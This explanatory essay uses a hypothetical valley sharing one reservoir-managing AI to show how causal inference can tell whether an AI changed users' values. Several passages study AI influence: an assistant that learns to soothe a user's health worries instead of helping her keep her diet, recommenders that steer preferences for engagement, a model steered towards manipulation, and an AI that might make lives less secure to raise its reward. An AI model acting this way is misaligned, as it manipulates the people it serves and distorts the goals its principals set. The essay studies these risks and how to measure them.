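# Did AI Change These People's Values? Separating AI Influence from Other Causes

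## The question and the basic terms

When the values of a group of artificial intelligence (AI) users change, the AI may have contributed, or the group may have changed for unrelated reasons. Telling these apart is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened otherwise. The distinction matters in practice when several groups share one AI whose goals depend on what those groups value.

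Suppose farmers, townspeople and river fishers in a valley all depend on one reservoir. They agree to let an AI decide when to store and release water, and they set its goals to give the farmers a weight of 40%, the town 35% and the fishers 25%. About half the town uses its chat assistant, which explains the AI's decisions and answers questions about water. Every two years a survey asks residents how much various values matter to them. The town's average score for security, on a scale from 1 to 6, rises from 4.0 in the first survey to 4.5 in the second. A town that cares more about security wants a fuller reservoir, which leaves less water in the river for the fish. The fishers say the AI caused the change by talking to the town about drought for two years. The townspeople say the cause was the drought itself, which happened during the same period.

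### Why the cause could matter

The valley has a negotiated AI target, which here means a set of goals that several parties agree on for an AI they share. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call each party a principal, a person or group whose values the AI should serve. In the simplest version, the AI maximises a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃, where U₁ measures how good an outcome is by the farmers' standards and w₁ is the farmers' weight. The usual justification is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals hold the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, any policy that can't be changed to help one principal without hurting another maximises a sum of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes, on practical, political and foundational grounds, that adding up preferences is the right way to serve many people.

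A moral parliament gives seats to moral views instead of parties. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates trade votes and look for compromises before they vote. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord favour, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a majority doesn't win every time. For a whole population, one can instead weight each theory by the proportion of people who endorse it, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) do in *Accounting for Context*. If 30 of every 100 valley residents hold a view that puts safety first, and two years later 40 do, that view goes from 30 delegates out of 100 to 40.

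If the town's values change, under the negotiated target it keeps its 35% share and uses it to push for something else, while in a parliament the shares change. Either way the fishers lose water, and if the AI caused the change in values, it has helped to set its own goals.

An AI could change a person's values without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than holding her to the diet. Alice then ends up content with eating habits she had wanted to avoid. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier preferences or her later ones.

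The valley may have good reason to keep some of the changes the AI causes. For example, the AI may have alerted people to a risk they had underrated. The essay sequence *The Value Change Problem* counts it as a failure when an AI blocks legitimate value change, as well as when it causes illegitimate change. Whether a change was legitimate is a separate question from what caused it, but principals who want to treat AI-caused changes differently when they revise the weights need some way to recognise them. Even unconfirmed suspicion of AI influence can do damage if it keeps the principals from agreeing. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that parties who cannot agree on a shared AI's policy may prefer separate systems, which between states could mean an arms race.

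### Values, attitudes and beliefs

The valley's survey asked about values. A value is a general goal that guides choices across many situations, and its importance shows in comparison with other values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses the term this way. A townsperson who seeks safety at home, at work and in old age, and gives up some income or excitement for it, holds security as a value. Her value priorities are how important she says each of her values is, relative to the others, at a given moment.

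An attitude is a judgement for or against one particular thing, such as a ban on watering gardens. A factual belief is about how the world is, for example that the reservoir will run dry one summer in five, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone wants.

Beliefs, attitudes and values can change separately. If the assistant convinces someone that dry summers are twice as likely as she thought, this new belief may change her attitude to the watering ban, so that she now supports it, while she values security exactly as much as before. The fishers might still object, but their complaint would be about the information, which they could check against rainfall records.

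Differing beliefs can also give principals a reason to let the weights change while everyone's values stay fixed. Critch and Russell show this with a cake that a robot will divide. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. Both would therefore agree to this bet in advance, and the later shift in weight towards the better forecaster settles it.

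The most widely used framework for values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) explain in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* that Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, tend to rise together, while values on opposite sides conflict, as security does with stimulation and self-direction. If a town's residents start to give security more priority, they are therefore probably giving some other value less.

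### What else changes values

Schwartz, as summarised by Leijen and colleagues, lists wars, economic crises and pandemics among the sources of value change in adults, and a drought belongs with them. He also lists the physical decline of ageing and life events such as leaving school, marrying, becoming a parent or retiring. The drought, ageing and life events like these all occurred in the valley during the two years, among both users and non-users of the assistant. News can also have an effect, since people who read about a drought elsewhere may start to worry about their own reservoir. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add the influence of other people, through imitation and social norms, and of the tools and media through which people experience the world, including AI systems.

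A group's average can change even when no one's values do. If one townsperson in ten dies or moves away between two surveys, and the newcomers score one point higher on security than the people they replace, the town's average rises by 0.1. Over decades, younger cohorts with different formative experiences take the place of older ones, a process called generational replacement. Surveying the same people both times removes this cause. A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old differ both in age and in the events they have lived through.

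The causes also work together. The drought may have led people to ask the assistant questions, and its answers may have deepened their worry. It is then better to ask how much the town's values differ from what they would have been in the same drought without the assistant, because the question of whether the drought or the AI changed them has no good answer.

### The effect as a comparison

To make that question exact, one first has to name the AI exposure, the contact with AI whose effect is at issue. Here it is two years of access to the assistant and regular use of it. Write Y(1) for a resident's security score at the second survey with the exposure, and Y(0) for the same resident's score on the same day without it. The effect of the exposure on that resident is

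Y(1) − Y(0).

Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes because, before the exposure, either could still occur. Only one ever does, so if a resident used the assistant, the survey can record her Y(1), but nobody can ever observe her Y(0). Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He also stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The assistant's effect has no definite size until someone specifies this alternative, or baseline, which could be nothing, a leaflet or a different chatbot.

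The table uses four residents to represent the town. It lists both potential outcomes for each resident, which no real survey could do. The score that the second survey records is in bold.

| Resident | Uses the assistant | First survey | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 4.3 | 4.9 | **5.3** | 0.4 |
| Ben | yes | 4.1 | 4.7 | **4.7** | 0.0 |
| Carla | no | 3.9 | **4.1** | 4.5 | 0.4 |
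| Dev | no | 3.7 | **3.9** | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The assistant raised Ana's score, did not change Ben's, and would have raised Carla's if she had used it. The average effect is the mean of the last column, 0.2 points.

A researcher has to estimate the 0.2 effect using only the numbers that can be observed. A before-and-after comparison uses Ana and Ben's averages, which were 4.2 in the first survey and 5.0 in the second. That rise of 0.8 is four times the effect. The other 0.6 would have happened anyway, since they would have averaged 4.8 without the assistant.

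Before-and-after comparisons work for a light switch, Holland's example. Someone who flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on can assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumes that the result without the treatment does not change over time, and that measuring it first does not alter the later result. Those assumptions are plausible for a lamp over two seconds, but not for a person's values over two years with a drought in between.

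Comparing users with non-users does worse still. In the second survey Ana and Ben average 5.0, Carla and Dev 4.0, and the gap of 1.0 is five times the effect. It breaks down like this:

gap between users and non-users = average effect on the users + gap that would exist without the assistant

or 1.0 = 0.2 + 0.8. Half of that 0.8 was already there in the first survey. The drought produced the rest, because it raised Ana's and Ben's scores by 0.6 and Carla's and Dev's by only 0.2. Imagine that Ana and Ben were the ones who worried about water from the start. Worried people open the assistant more often, and a drought affects them more strongly. Their worry is then a confounder, something that affects both who uses AI and how their values move.

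Comparing the changes does not fully fix both problems. The users rose by 0.8 and the non-users by 0.2, a difference of 0.6. This is closer to the true effect of 0.2 but still three times too large, because the drought did not affect the two pairs equally. Estimates can also be too low. After two wet years that calmed everybody down, a before-and-after comparison might have found no change even though the assistant was pushing scores up by 0.2.

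The fishers' complaint is about the whole town, whose average rose from 4.0 to 4.5. Without the assistant, the average would have risen to 4.4. So the assistant accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5 rise, assuming Carla and Dev picked up nothing from their neighbours' chats.

We can get around the fundamental problem if we settle for an average effect. This equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and Holland points out that different people can supply the two averages. Users can supply the average with the assistant and non-users the average without it, provided the two groups would have scored alike under the same conditions. The comparison of Ana and Ben with Carla and Dev does not meet this condition. Even when a comparison does, the result is an average that can hide differences between people. It would be 0.2 in a town where everyone moved by 0.2, and also in this one, where half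 the people moved by 0.4 and half did not move at all.

### Reading the size of an effect

Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average.

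Suppose the SD of security scores across the whole town is 0.8. An effect of 0.2 points is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the town's scores to above about 60 in every 100 neighbours. Researchers can use SD units to compare studies with different questionnaire scales, but the size of an effect in SD units depends on who took part. In a town where answers cluster more tightly, with an SD of 0.4, the same 0.2 points would be 0.5 SD.

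Any estimate also depends on which people happened to be in the study. Suppose researchers compare 200 residents who have the assistant with 200 who don't but are otherwise alike, and find a difference of 0.20 points. With an SD of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36 points, or 0.05 to 0.45 SD. If the researchers repeated the study many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Roughly, the data fit well with effects inside the interval and poorly with effects far outside it.

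With only 50 people in each group, the same difference of 0.20 would come with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.51. That interval includes zero, so the study could not rule out that the assistant had no effect. It also could not rule out an effect of half a point, so the result would not prove that the AI changed nothing.

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. If researchers compared 10,000 users with 10,000 non-users in a valley of people like Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, they would find a gap of about 1.0, with an interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.02, even though the effect would still be 0.2.

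## Which situation without AI to compare with

The table of four residents gave each one a single score for life without the assistant, but "without the assistant" can describe several situations. Ana might be the only person in town who lacks it, or nobody might have it. She might follow the drought in the newspaper instead, or through a different chatbot. The choice of situation to compare with can even reverse an effect. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

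### One shift, five effects

Ana's security score rose from 4.3 to 5.3. Suppose we could look up what her second score would have been in each alternative situation. The numbers in the table are invented, and we no longer assume that residents pick up nothing from one another's chats.

| Baseline | Ana's score at the baseline | AI effect (5.3 minus that score) |
|---|---|---|
| Her own starting values | 4.3 | +1.0 |
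| Ana has no assistant, her neighbours keep theirs | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| Nobody in town has the assistant | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| The town has an assistant that only reports water levels | 5.1 | +0.2 |
| Ana takes her questions to the local newspaper | 5.5 | −0.2 |

Ana scores lower when the whole town lacks the assistant than when only she does, because in the second case her neighbours still pass on some of what they hear from it. An assistant that only reported water levels would have worried her less than the real one did, while the newspaper, with its photographs of cracked mud, would have worried her more.

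Each of the five effects is correct for its own comparison. If the fishers say the AI raised Ana's score by 1.0 and the townspeople say the AI lowered it by 0.2, they may still agree on every fact about her.

### What each comparison leaves out

Using starting values as the baseline repeats the before-and-after comparison, which attributes the effects of everything else that happened in those two years to the AI. It is the easiest option because the first survey already recorded those values. But 0.6 of Ana's 1.0-point change would have happened even if she had not had the assistant and her neighbours had kept it.

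Starting values are also a poor guide to what an AI should protect. In the 2024 paper with the example of Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps serving the preferences its user Charlie had at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Comparing Ana's values with those she would hold if she alone had no assistant measures the effect of her own use. A randomized trial that gives some residents access and withholds it from others estimates the same effect on average. However, this baseline still includes anything Ana hears from neighbours who use the assistant (spillover), so the measured effect leaves it out.

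Social media users may want to keep a platform if they alone would lose it, yet prefer that nobody had it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate it while everyone else stayed on. But the average user was willing to pay $24 to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate it.

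The students were pricing an app, not reporting their values, but an AI effect on values could reverse in the same way. The assistant might calm each person who talks to it, while the talk about water it sets off makes the whole town more anxious. One user who gave it up would then worry more, even though everyone would worry less if the whole town gave it up. The fishers object to the town having the assistant at all, so the comparison with a town where nobody has it fits their complaint best. That comparison is hard to make because it requires similar towns without the assistant.

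Switching an AI off today is also different from never having had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved attitudes to policy and current political news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among those who already had the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since the algorithmic feed was the default and the others had presumably opted out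 of it. Still, if long-standing users don't change when a trial takes their AI away, the AI may have changed them earlier.

Principals who have already agreed to share an AI may care more about the choice between designs. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), some participants talked to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, some talked to a model without that steering, and some used flip cards with no AI. On health topics, the steered model reversed people's beliefs more often than either alternative. The unsteered model was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held. These results concern beliefs, not values, but they show that an AI can have less influence than the source it replaces, so the minus sign in Ana's last row is a real possibility.

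A comparison between designs misses any effect they share. If every chatbot on the market raised security scores by 0.2, comparing any two would give an effect of zero. "Using the assistant" may also cover several different things. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes this point about "starting breastfeeding", which includes mothers who stop within three months and mothers who continue, whether the milk comes from the breast or a bottle. Two years of "using the assistant" could span several model updates and include both a resident who checks the water level and one who talks through her fears every night.

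The source that the AI replaced is often the most realistic baseline, because people who lose one source of information usually turn to another. If Ana would otherwise have asked a friend, the extra effect of the AI may be small. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems in experiments are often at least as effective as non-expert humans at changing people's views, so the extra effect could be zero. Even then, the AI may have changed Ana's views, but a friend would have changed them just as much. Across a whole town, one assistant may push a thousand people the same way, whereas a thousand friends push in many directions and much of their influence cancels out.

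Some epidemiologists think that this demand for an exact alternative can go too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that even obesity is too vague to have a definite effect on mortality, because the effect of losing weight depends on whether people lose it through exercise or liposuction. The paper objects that researchers could then study only interventions, and would have to stop treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes, a practice that has served epidemiology well. This is a fair defence of loose causal talk at the start of an inquiry, when "AI is changing this town" can be a reasonable suspicion even if nobody has specified a baseline. But principals who want to put a number into an agreement can't choose between −0.2 and 1.0 without saying which comparison they mean.

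### Natural preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to calculate a baseline of this kind for recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, a list of numbers that can change at every step. Each item of content is also a vector. When the user picks item xₜ, her engagement is the dot product xₜ·uₜ. In the paper's simulation, the vectors have two dimensions and length 1, so a preference is a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's direction and the item's, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

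Ideally, the baseline would be how the user's preferences would develop if she could take in all the available content herself, with no recommender choosing for her. Nobody can collect data on such a person. Carroll and colleagues therefore substitute a recommender that selects content at random, and they call the changes that happen under it natural preference shifts. They measure how far a real recommender departs from this baseline with

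D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ*]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks from the real recommender's feed, uₜ is her preference under that recommender, and uₜ* is the preference she would have had at the baseline. E is the average over random outcomes, and Σₜ adds up the steps. Suppose the recommender has turned a user's taste 60 degrees away from its natural direction, and she picks an item that suits her new taste exactly. The item scores 1 by her new preferences and cos 60° = 0.5 by her natural ones, so this step adds 0.5 to the distance.

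Unlike an ordinary distance, D can stay the same when the user's taste has moved. If she picks an item halfway between her two possible tastes, the item scores the same under both, so that step adds nothing to D even though her taste has moved by 60 degrees. D can also be negative, when the items she picks suit the baseline preferences better than her actual ones.

Real preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The users' tastes started near 130 degrees on the circle and tended to move towards two other regions, around 80 and 270 degrees, because users there choose more predictably and engage more with their feeds, especially at 270. With random content, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement, drove them towards 270.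 A recommender that maximised only the engagement from the next choice also pushed them towards 270, but less strongly.

The simulation produced 10,000 user histories, each ten steps long. A neural network trained on three quarters of them learned to infer preferences from what users saw and what they picked, given a rule for how preferences lead to choices. It did almost as well on the remaining histories as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change.

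The researchers then trained recommenders with and without a penalty for moving users away from two baselines, their starting preferences and their natural ones. The table shows total engagement, evaluated using three sets of preferences and averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The rows add up only approximately because of rounding.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
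|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the unpenalised reinforcement-learning system were the most engaged when judged by the preferences they ended up with, with a score of 7.49. The same feed scores −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would naturally have had. D is therefore 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the short-sighted system and 0.71 for the penalised reinforcement-learning system. The penalised system's D becomes negative when measured from starting preferences instead (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93).

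The score of 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because training rewarded this system for the same three quantities that make up the score. It does show that the penalty works in the simulation, although engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

A second test matters more for measuring influence. The researchers trained a penalised and an unpenalised system on the learned model of users instead of the true rules, then scored both systems under each. The learned model ranked the two correctly but got the sizes wrong. It estimated the unpenalised system's engagement by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A developer who only has to choose the better recommender could tolerate this error, but it would be serious for principals who want to know how far an AI has moved them.

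A random recommender is a doubtful substitute for no AI, because its users still spend their time on a feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, found in another simulation that preferences drifted even under completely random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The result also depends on the catalogue. If most of the available videos are about disasters, most of a random selection will be too. Someone without a feed would be reading a newspaper, talking to friends or asleep, rather than looking at random content. The comparison doesn't work at all for chatbots, because random replies would be gibberish.

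Carroll and colleagues concede much of this. They present the random feed as an approximation and say that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. They chose a simulation in which manipulating users benefits the recommender, which may not be true everywhere. They also expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users did not have. They use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, and say that this does not capture long-term preferences well. It captures a value such as security even less well.

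Nobody appears to have applied the method to real users or to chatbots since. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes it as a proposal for learning preference changes from data. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person would have changed if the AI had done nothing. They acknowledge that what counts as the AI doing nothing is hard to specify in practice, and they leave work with real human data to the future. The experiment on X involved real users and avoided this problem by using the chronological feed as its baseline, which people actually had.

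### Persuasion, information and changed lives

An AI can change someone's values in several ways. Elena used to open the reservoir's sluice gates by hand, but the AI now controls them and she has lost her job. Her security score has risen from 4.0 to 5.0 over the two years. The exposure here is the whole AI, including its chat assistant and its control of the gates.

We can draw a diagram with "AI" on the left and "Elena's security score" on the right, where an arrow means that one thing influences another. One arrow runs straight from AI to the score and stands for persuasion, such as the assistant urging her to put safety first. A second route, the information route, runs from AI to her beliefs about the water supply and then to her score. A third runs from AI through her job to her score. The drought has its own arrows to her beliefs and her score.

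An effect is indirect if it passes through one of the boxes and direct if it passes through none. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how detailed the diagram is, since persuasion must also work through something in Elena's mind, and a more detailed diagram would have a box for it.

Persuasion and true information are hard to separate because one sentence can contain both. When the assistant says "the reservoir was nearly empty last August, and you have children to think of", it gives a fact and makes an appeal. One way to separate them is to compare the assistant's effect with that of a leaflet containing the same facts. Any additional effect comes from how the assistant talks.

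Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that can separate the job route from the rest. For simplicity, treat persuasion and information together as the direct effect. The calculation needs Elena's score in four situations, two of which mix parts of different worlds:

| | Keeps her job | Loses her job |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| With the AI | 4.2 | 5.0 |

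She loses her job if the AI arrives and keeps it otherwise, so the total effect is 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. The natural direct effect is the change if the AI arrives but she keeps her job, as she would have without the AI, which is 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2. The natural indirect effect is the change if the AI does not arrive but she loses her job, as she would have with it, which is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5.

These two effects add up to 0.7, but the total effect is 1.0. The remaining 0.3 arises because the assistant's warnings affect Elena more once she has no wage. The direct and indirect effects would add up exactly to the total in a linear model, where the effect of each cause doesn't depend on the others. Otherwise, anyone who wants to split Elena's change into percentages has to decide how to treat the remainder.

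These effects are harder to measure than to define. Pearl points out that an ordinary experiment generally can't provide the average natural direct effect, because it doesn't show what jobs the treated people would have had without the treatment. Researchers need extra assumptions to estimate it. A trial that randomly gave residents access to the assistant would miss the job route because the AI operates the gates for everyone in the valley, so Elena would be out of work in either group.

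Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of diagram to change an AI's incentives. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective removes the reward an AI could earn by changing the delicate part. To score an action, the developer works out what state the delicate part would have been in under some default behaviour and calculates the reward as if it were in that state.

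In their toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. The equivalent for the valley would be to score the AI's water plans by the values residents would have had under the default, so that the AI would gain nothing by making people easier to satisfy.

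The default can be the behaviour of a trusted alternative system, a forecast of how the delicate part tends to develop, or its starting state. In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, all three slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with the trusted system slowing it slightly more. The choice of baseline therefore mattered little for training there, whereas in Ana's table it determines even the sign of the effect.

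Removing an AI's incentive to change people's preferences does not remove its effect on those preferences. In the simulation, preferences still drifted, as they did under random recommendations. If developers train the valley's AI without this incentive, the fishers have some assurance that it does not use the town's values as a means to an end, but they still don't know whether it changed those values.

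### Whether a lost job counts

If the baseline is a valley without the AI, then the AI caused the change in Elena's values, because without it she would have kept her job and her score would have stayed at 4.0. Excluding influence that works through jobs would also create a loophole. An AI whose rewards grow as residents become more security-minded could increase its rewards by making their lives less secure, without communicating with them.

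The case against counting it is that Elena is responding to her real situation. People who lose a job for other reasons may also come to care more about security, and we don't usually attribute their new priorities to someone else. If the principals discounted every value change the AI caused, they would discount the views of the people it had harmed.

Courts face a similar choice about which routes matter. In Pearl's example of hiring discrimination, a US court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Race may also affect the hiring decision through the applicant's qualifications. The court does not deny this, but leaves that route out because the lawsuit is not about it. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

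The valley could therefore count Elena's lost job as an AI effect and report it separately from persuasion and information. The principals could then discount changes from persuasion while giving full weight to those from losing work. They would still need to say what would have controlled the gates without the AI. Compared with Elena opening the gates by hand, the AI caused her to lose her job. If the valley would otherwise have installed a mechanical timer, she would have lost the job anyway, and changes in her values from losing it would not count as effects of the AI.

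## Telling a real value change from noise and ordinary drift

Real survey answers are less dependable than the exact scores used for the valley so far. The same person may answer differently a month later without having changed her mind, and some real changes fade within weeks. Before the principals argue about whether the drought or the assistant raised the town's score, they need to know how much such scores change without either cause.

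### How a survey measures values

Most researchers who use Schwartz's framework measure values with his Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes people in a sentence or two each, and respondents say how similar each person is to them. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. One of the security portraits describes someone who avoids anything that might endanger his or her safety. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, lists six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers usually score them so that 6 means most important, then average the scores for each value.

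Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle and sorts them into four broad groups. Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) lies opposite openness to change (self-direction and stimulation). Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. "Conservation" here means keeping life safe and orderly. Caring for nature belongs to universalism, so a townsperson who scores high on conservation may not care about the river.

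A newer version has 57 portraits and divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Rahman and colleagues used it in an experiment with chatbots. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Some people choose high numbers for almost everything, so to compare priorities, researchers subtract each person's mean answer from their score for each value. This is called centring. Suppose Farid's 21 answers average 5.0 and his security score is 5.5, while Greta's answers average 4.0 and her security score is 5.0. Farid has the higher raw score, but his centred score is +0.5 and Greta's is +1.0, so security stands out more among her values. GESIS recommends centring because attitudes and behaviour depend on how important opposing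 values are relative to each other.

Centring has a side effect. Suppose Greta raises all six of her answers on security, conformity and tradition by one point in the second survey and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The sum of her answers rises from 84 to 90, and their mean from 4.00 to 4.29.

| Greta's scores | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Security, raw | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Security, centred | +1.00 | +1.71 |
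| Stimulation, raw | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Stimulation, centred | −1.00 | −1.29 |

Her centred score for stimulation fell by 0.29, although she gave the same answers about it both times. Stimulation does matter less to her relative to her other values, but a researcher who reports that "security rose and stimulation fell" is counting one change twice.

Centring can also shrink a result. *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 215 adults nine months before the first lockdown and again two and four weeks into it. Between the first two surveys, the raw score for personal security rose from 4.85 to 4.96. But the average across all 19 values rose by 0.07, so only 0.04 of the 0.11-point rise was specific to security. The town's rise from 4.0 to 4.5 is also a raw change. If residents' answers to the whole questionnaire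 rose by 0.2 on average, the priority they gave security rose by only 0.3.

### Regression to the mean

The scores for single values are noisy. Because two portraits can't cover much, the scale's designers chose them for breadth. One security portrait is about safe surroundings, and the other is about a strong state. GESIS reports how closely the answers for one value agree with each other, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across 29 countries, the figure was 0.63 for security and only 0.40 for tradition.

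Test-retest reliability matters more for studying change. This is the correlation r between people's scores in two surveys, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to others and 0 if scores in the first survey don't help predict scores in the second. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues analysed, which used a different list of value items, the correlation between consecutive surveys one to three years apart averaged 0.53.

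When r is below 1, people with extreme first scores tend to have less extreme second scores. To see why, write a resident's two scores as

X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂

where T is the settled part of her score and e₁ and e₂ are passing influences, such as her mood or a misread question. The best straight-line prediction of X₂ from X₁ has a slope equal to their covariance (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of X₁. The passing influences are unrelated to T and to each other, so the two scores share only T, and the slope is Var(T)/Var(X₁). If scores are equally spread out in both surveys, this is also the correlation r. The line goes through the average of both surveys, so if that average has not changed,

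expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean).

Suppose the town's mean is 4.0 and r is 0.6. Residents who first score 5.0 will average 4.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 4.6 the second time. Their average falls by 0.4 even if nobody's values have changed. If the SD is 0.8, that drop is half an SD and twice the assistant's average effect in the four-resident example.

This can mislead researchers when they choose people based on their first answers. If the town offers a calming chatbot to its most security-minded residents, their scores will probably fall whether or not the chatbot does anything. A comparison group with the same high first scores would show the same fall. The town's overall average does not regress this way, because high scorers move down while low scorers move up. Its rise to 4.5 must have another explanation.

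### Changes that come from the survey

Participants may guess what the researchers want. If the company that runs the assistant sends out the survey under the title "Water safety and AI", some residents will give the answers they think the company hopes for. Asking the same questions of people who don't have the assistant helps only if they make the same guess.

Answering the questions can also change people. According to Rahman and colleagues, asking people to reflect on their values can shift the priorities they report. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) points out that repeated surveys may lead respondents to form firmer views. Respondents may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change.

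Scores from before and after a change in a survey's wording may not be comparable. The European Social Survey's values scale now has a shorter, reworded successor, and according to *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, scores from the two can't be compared directly. Even when the wording stays the same, people may use the scale differently from one survey to the next. Potocan and Nedelko (2023), in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, found that the average scores of 85 Slovenian business students fell for all four broad groups of values during lockdown. Priorities are relative, so the students can't have given every group a lower priority at once. More likely, they chose lower numbers overall or cared less about everything for a while.

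Centring removes a shift that affects every answer equally, but it can't correct for a change in what a question means to people. After two dry years, residents who used to take "secure surroundings" to mean safety from burglars may take it to mean a reliable water supply. A similar problem limits comparisons between countries. GESIS concludes that researchers can compare average scores on the 21-portrait scale within a country but not between countries. When principals come from different countries, it is therefore better to compare each group's answers with its own earlier ones.

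Dropout can also make values seem to change. Suppose 1,000 residents average 4.0 in the first survey, and the 600 who return for the second averaged 4.2 in the first. If those 600 still average 4.2, the town seems to have risen by 0.2, although the returning residents' average hasn't changed. Comparing the 600 with their own first answers solves this, but doesn't show whether the 400 who left changed. In Poland, Bojanowska and colleagues kept 215 of 1,161 participants. Those who stayed had an average age of 55, compared with 45 in the original sample. Leijen and colleagues used the 1,599 people who had answered all seven surveys, out of 6,700 at the start. They were also older than the original group, by about four years on average, and older people's values tend to change less.

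### Settled dispositions or active updating

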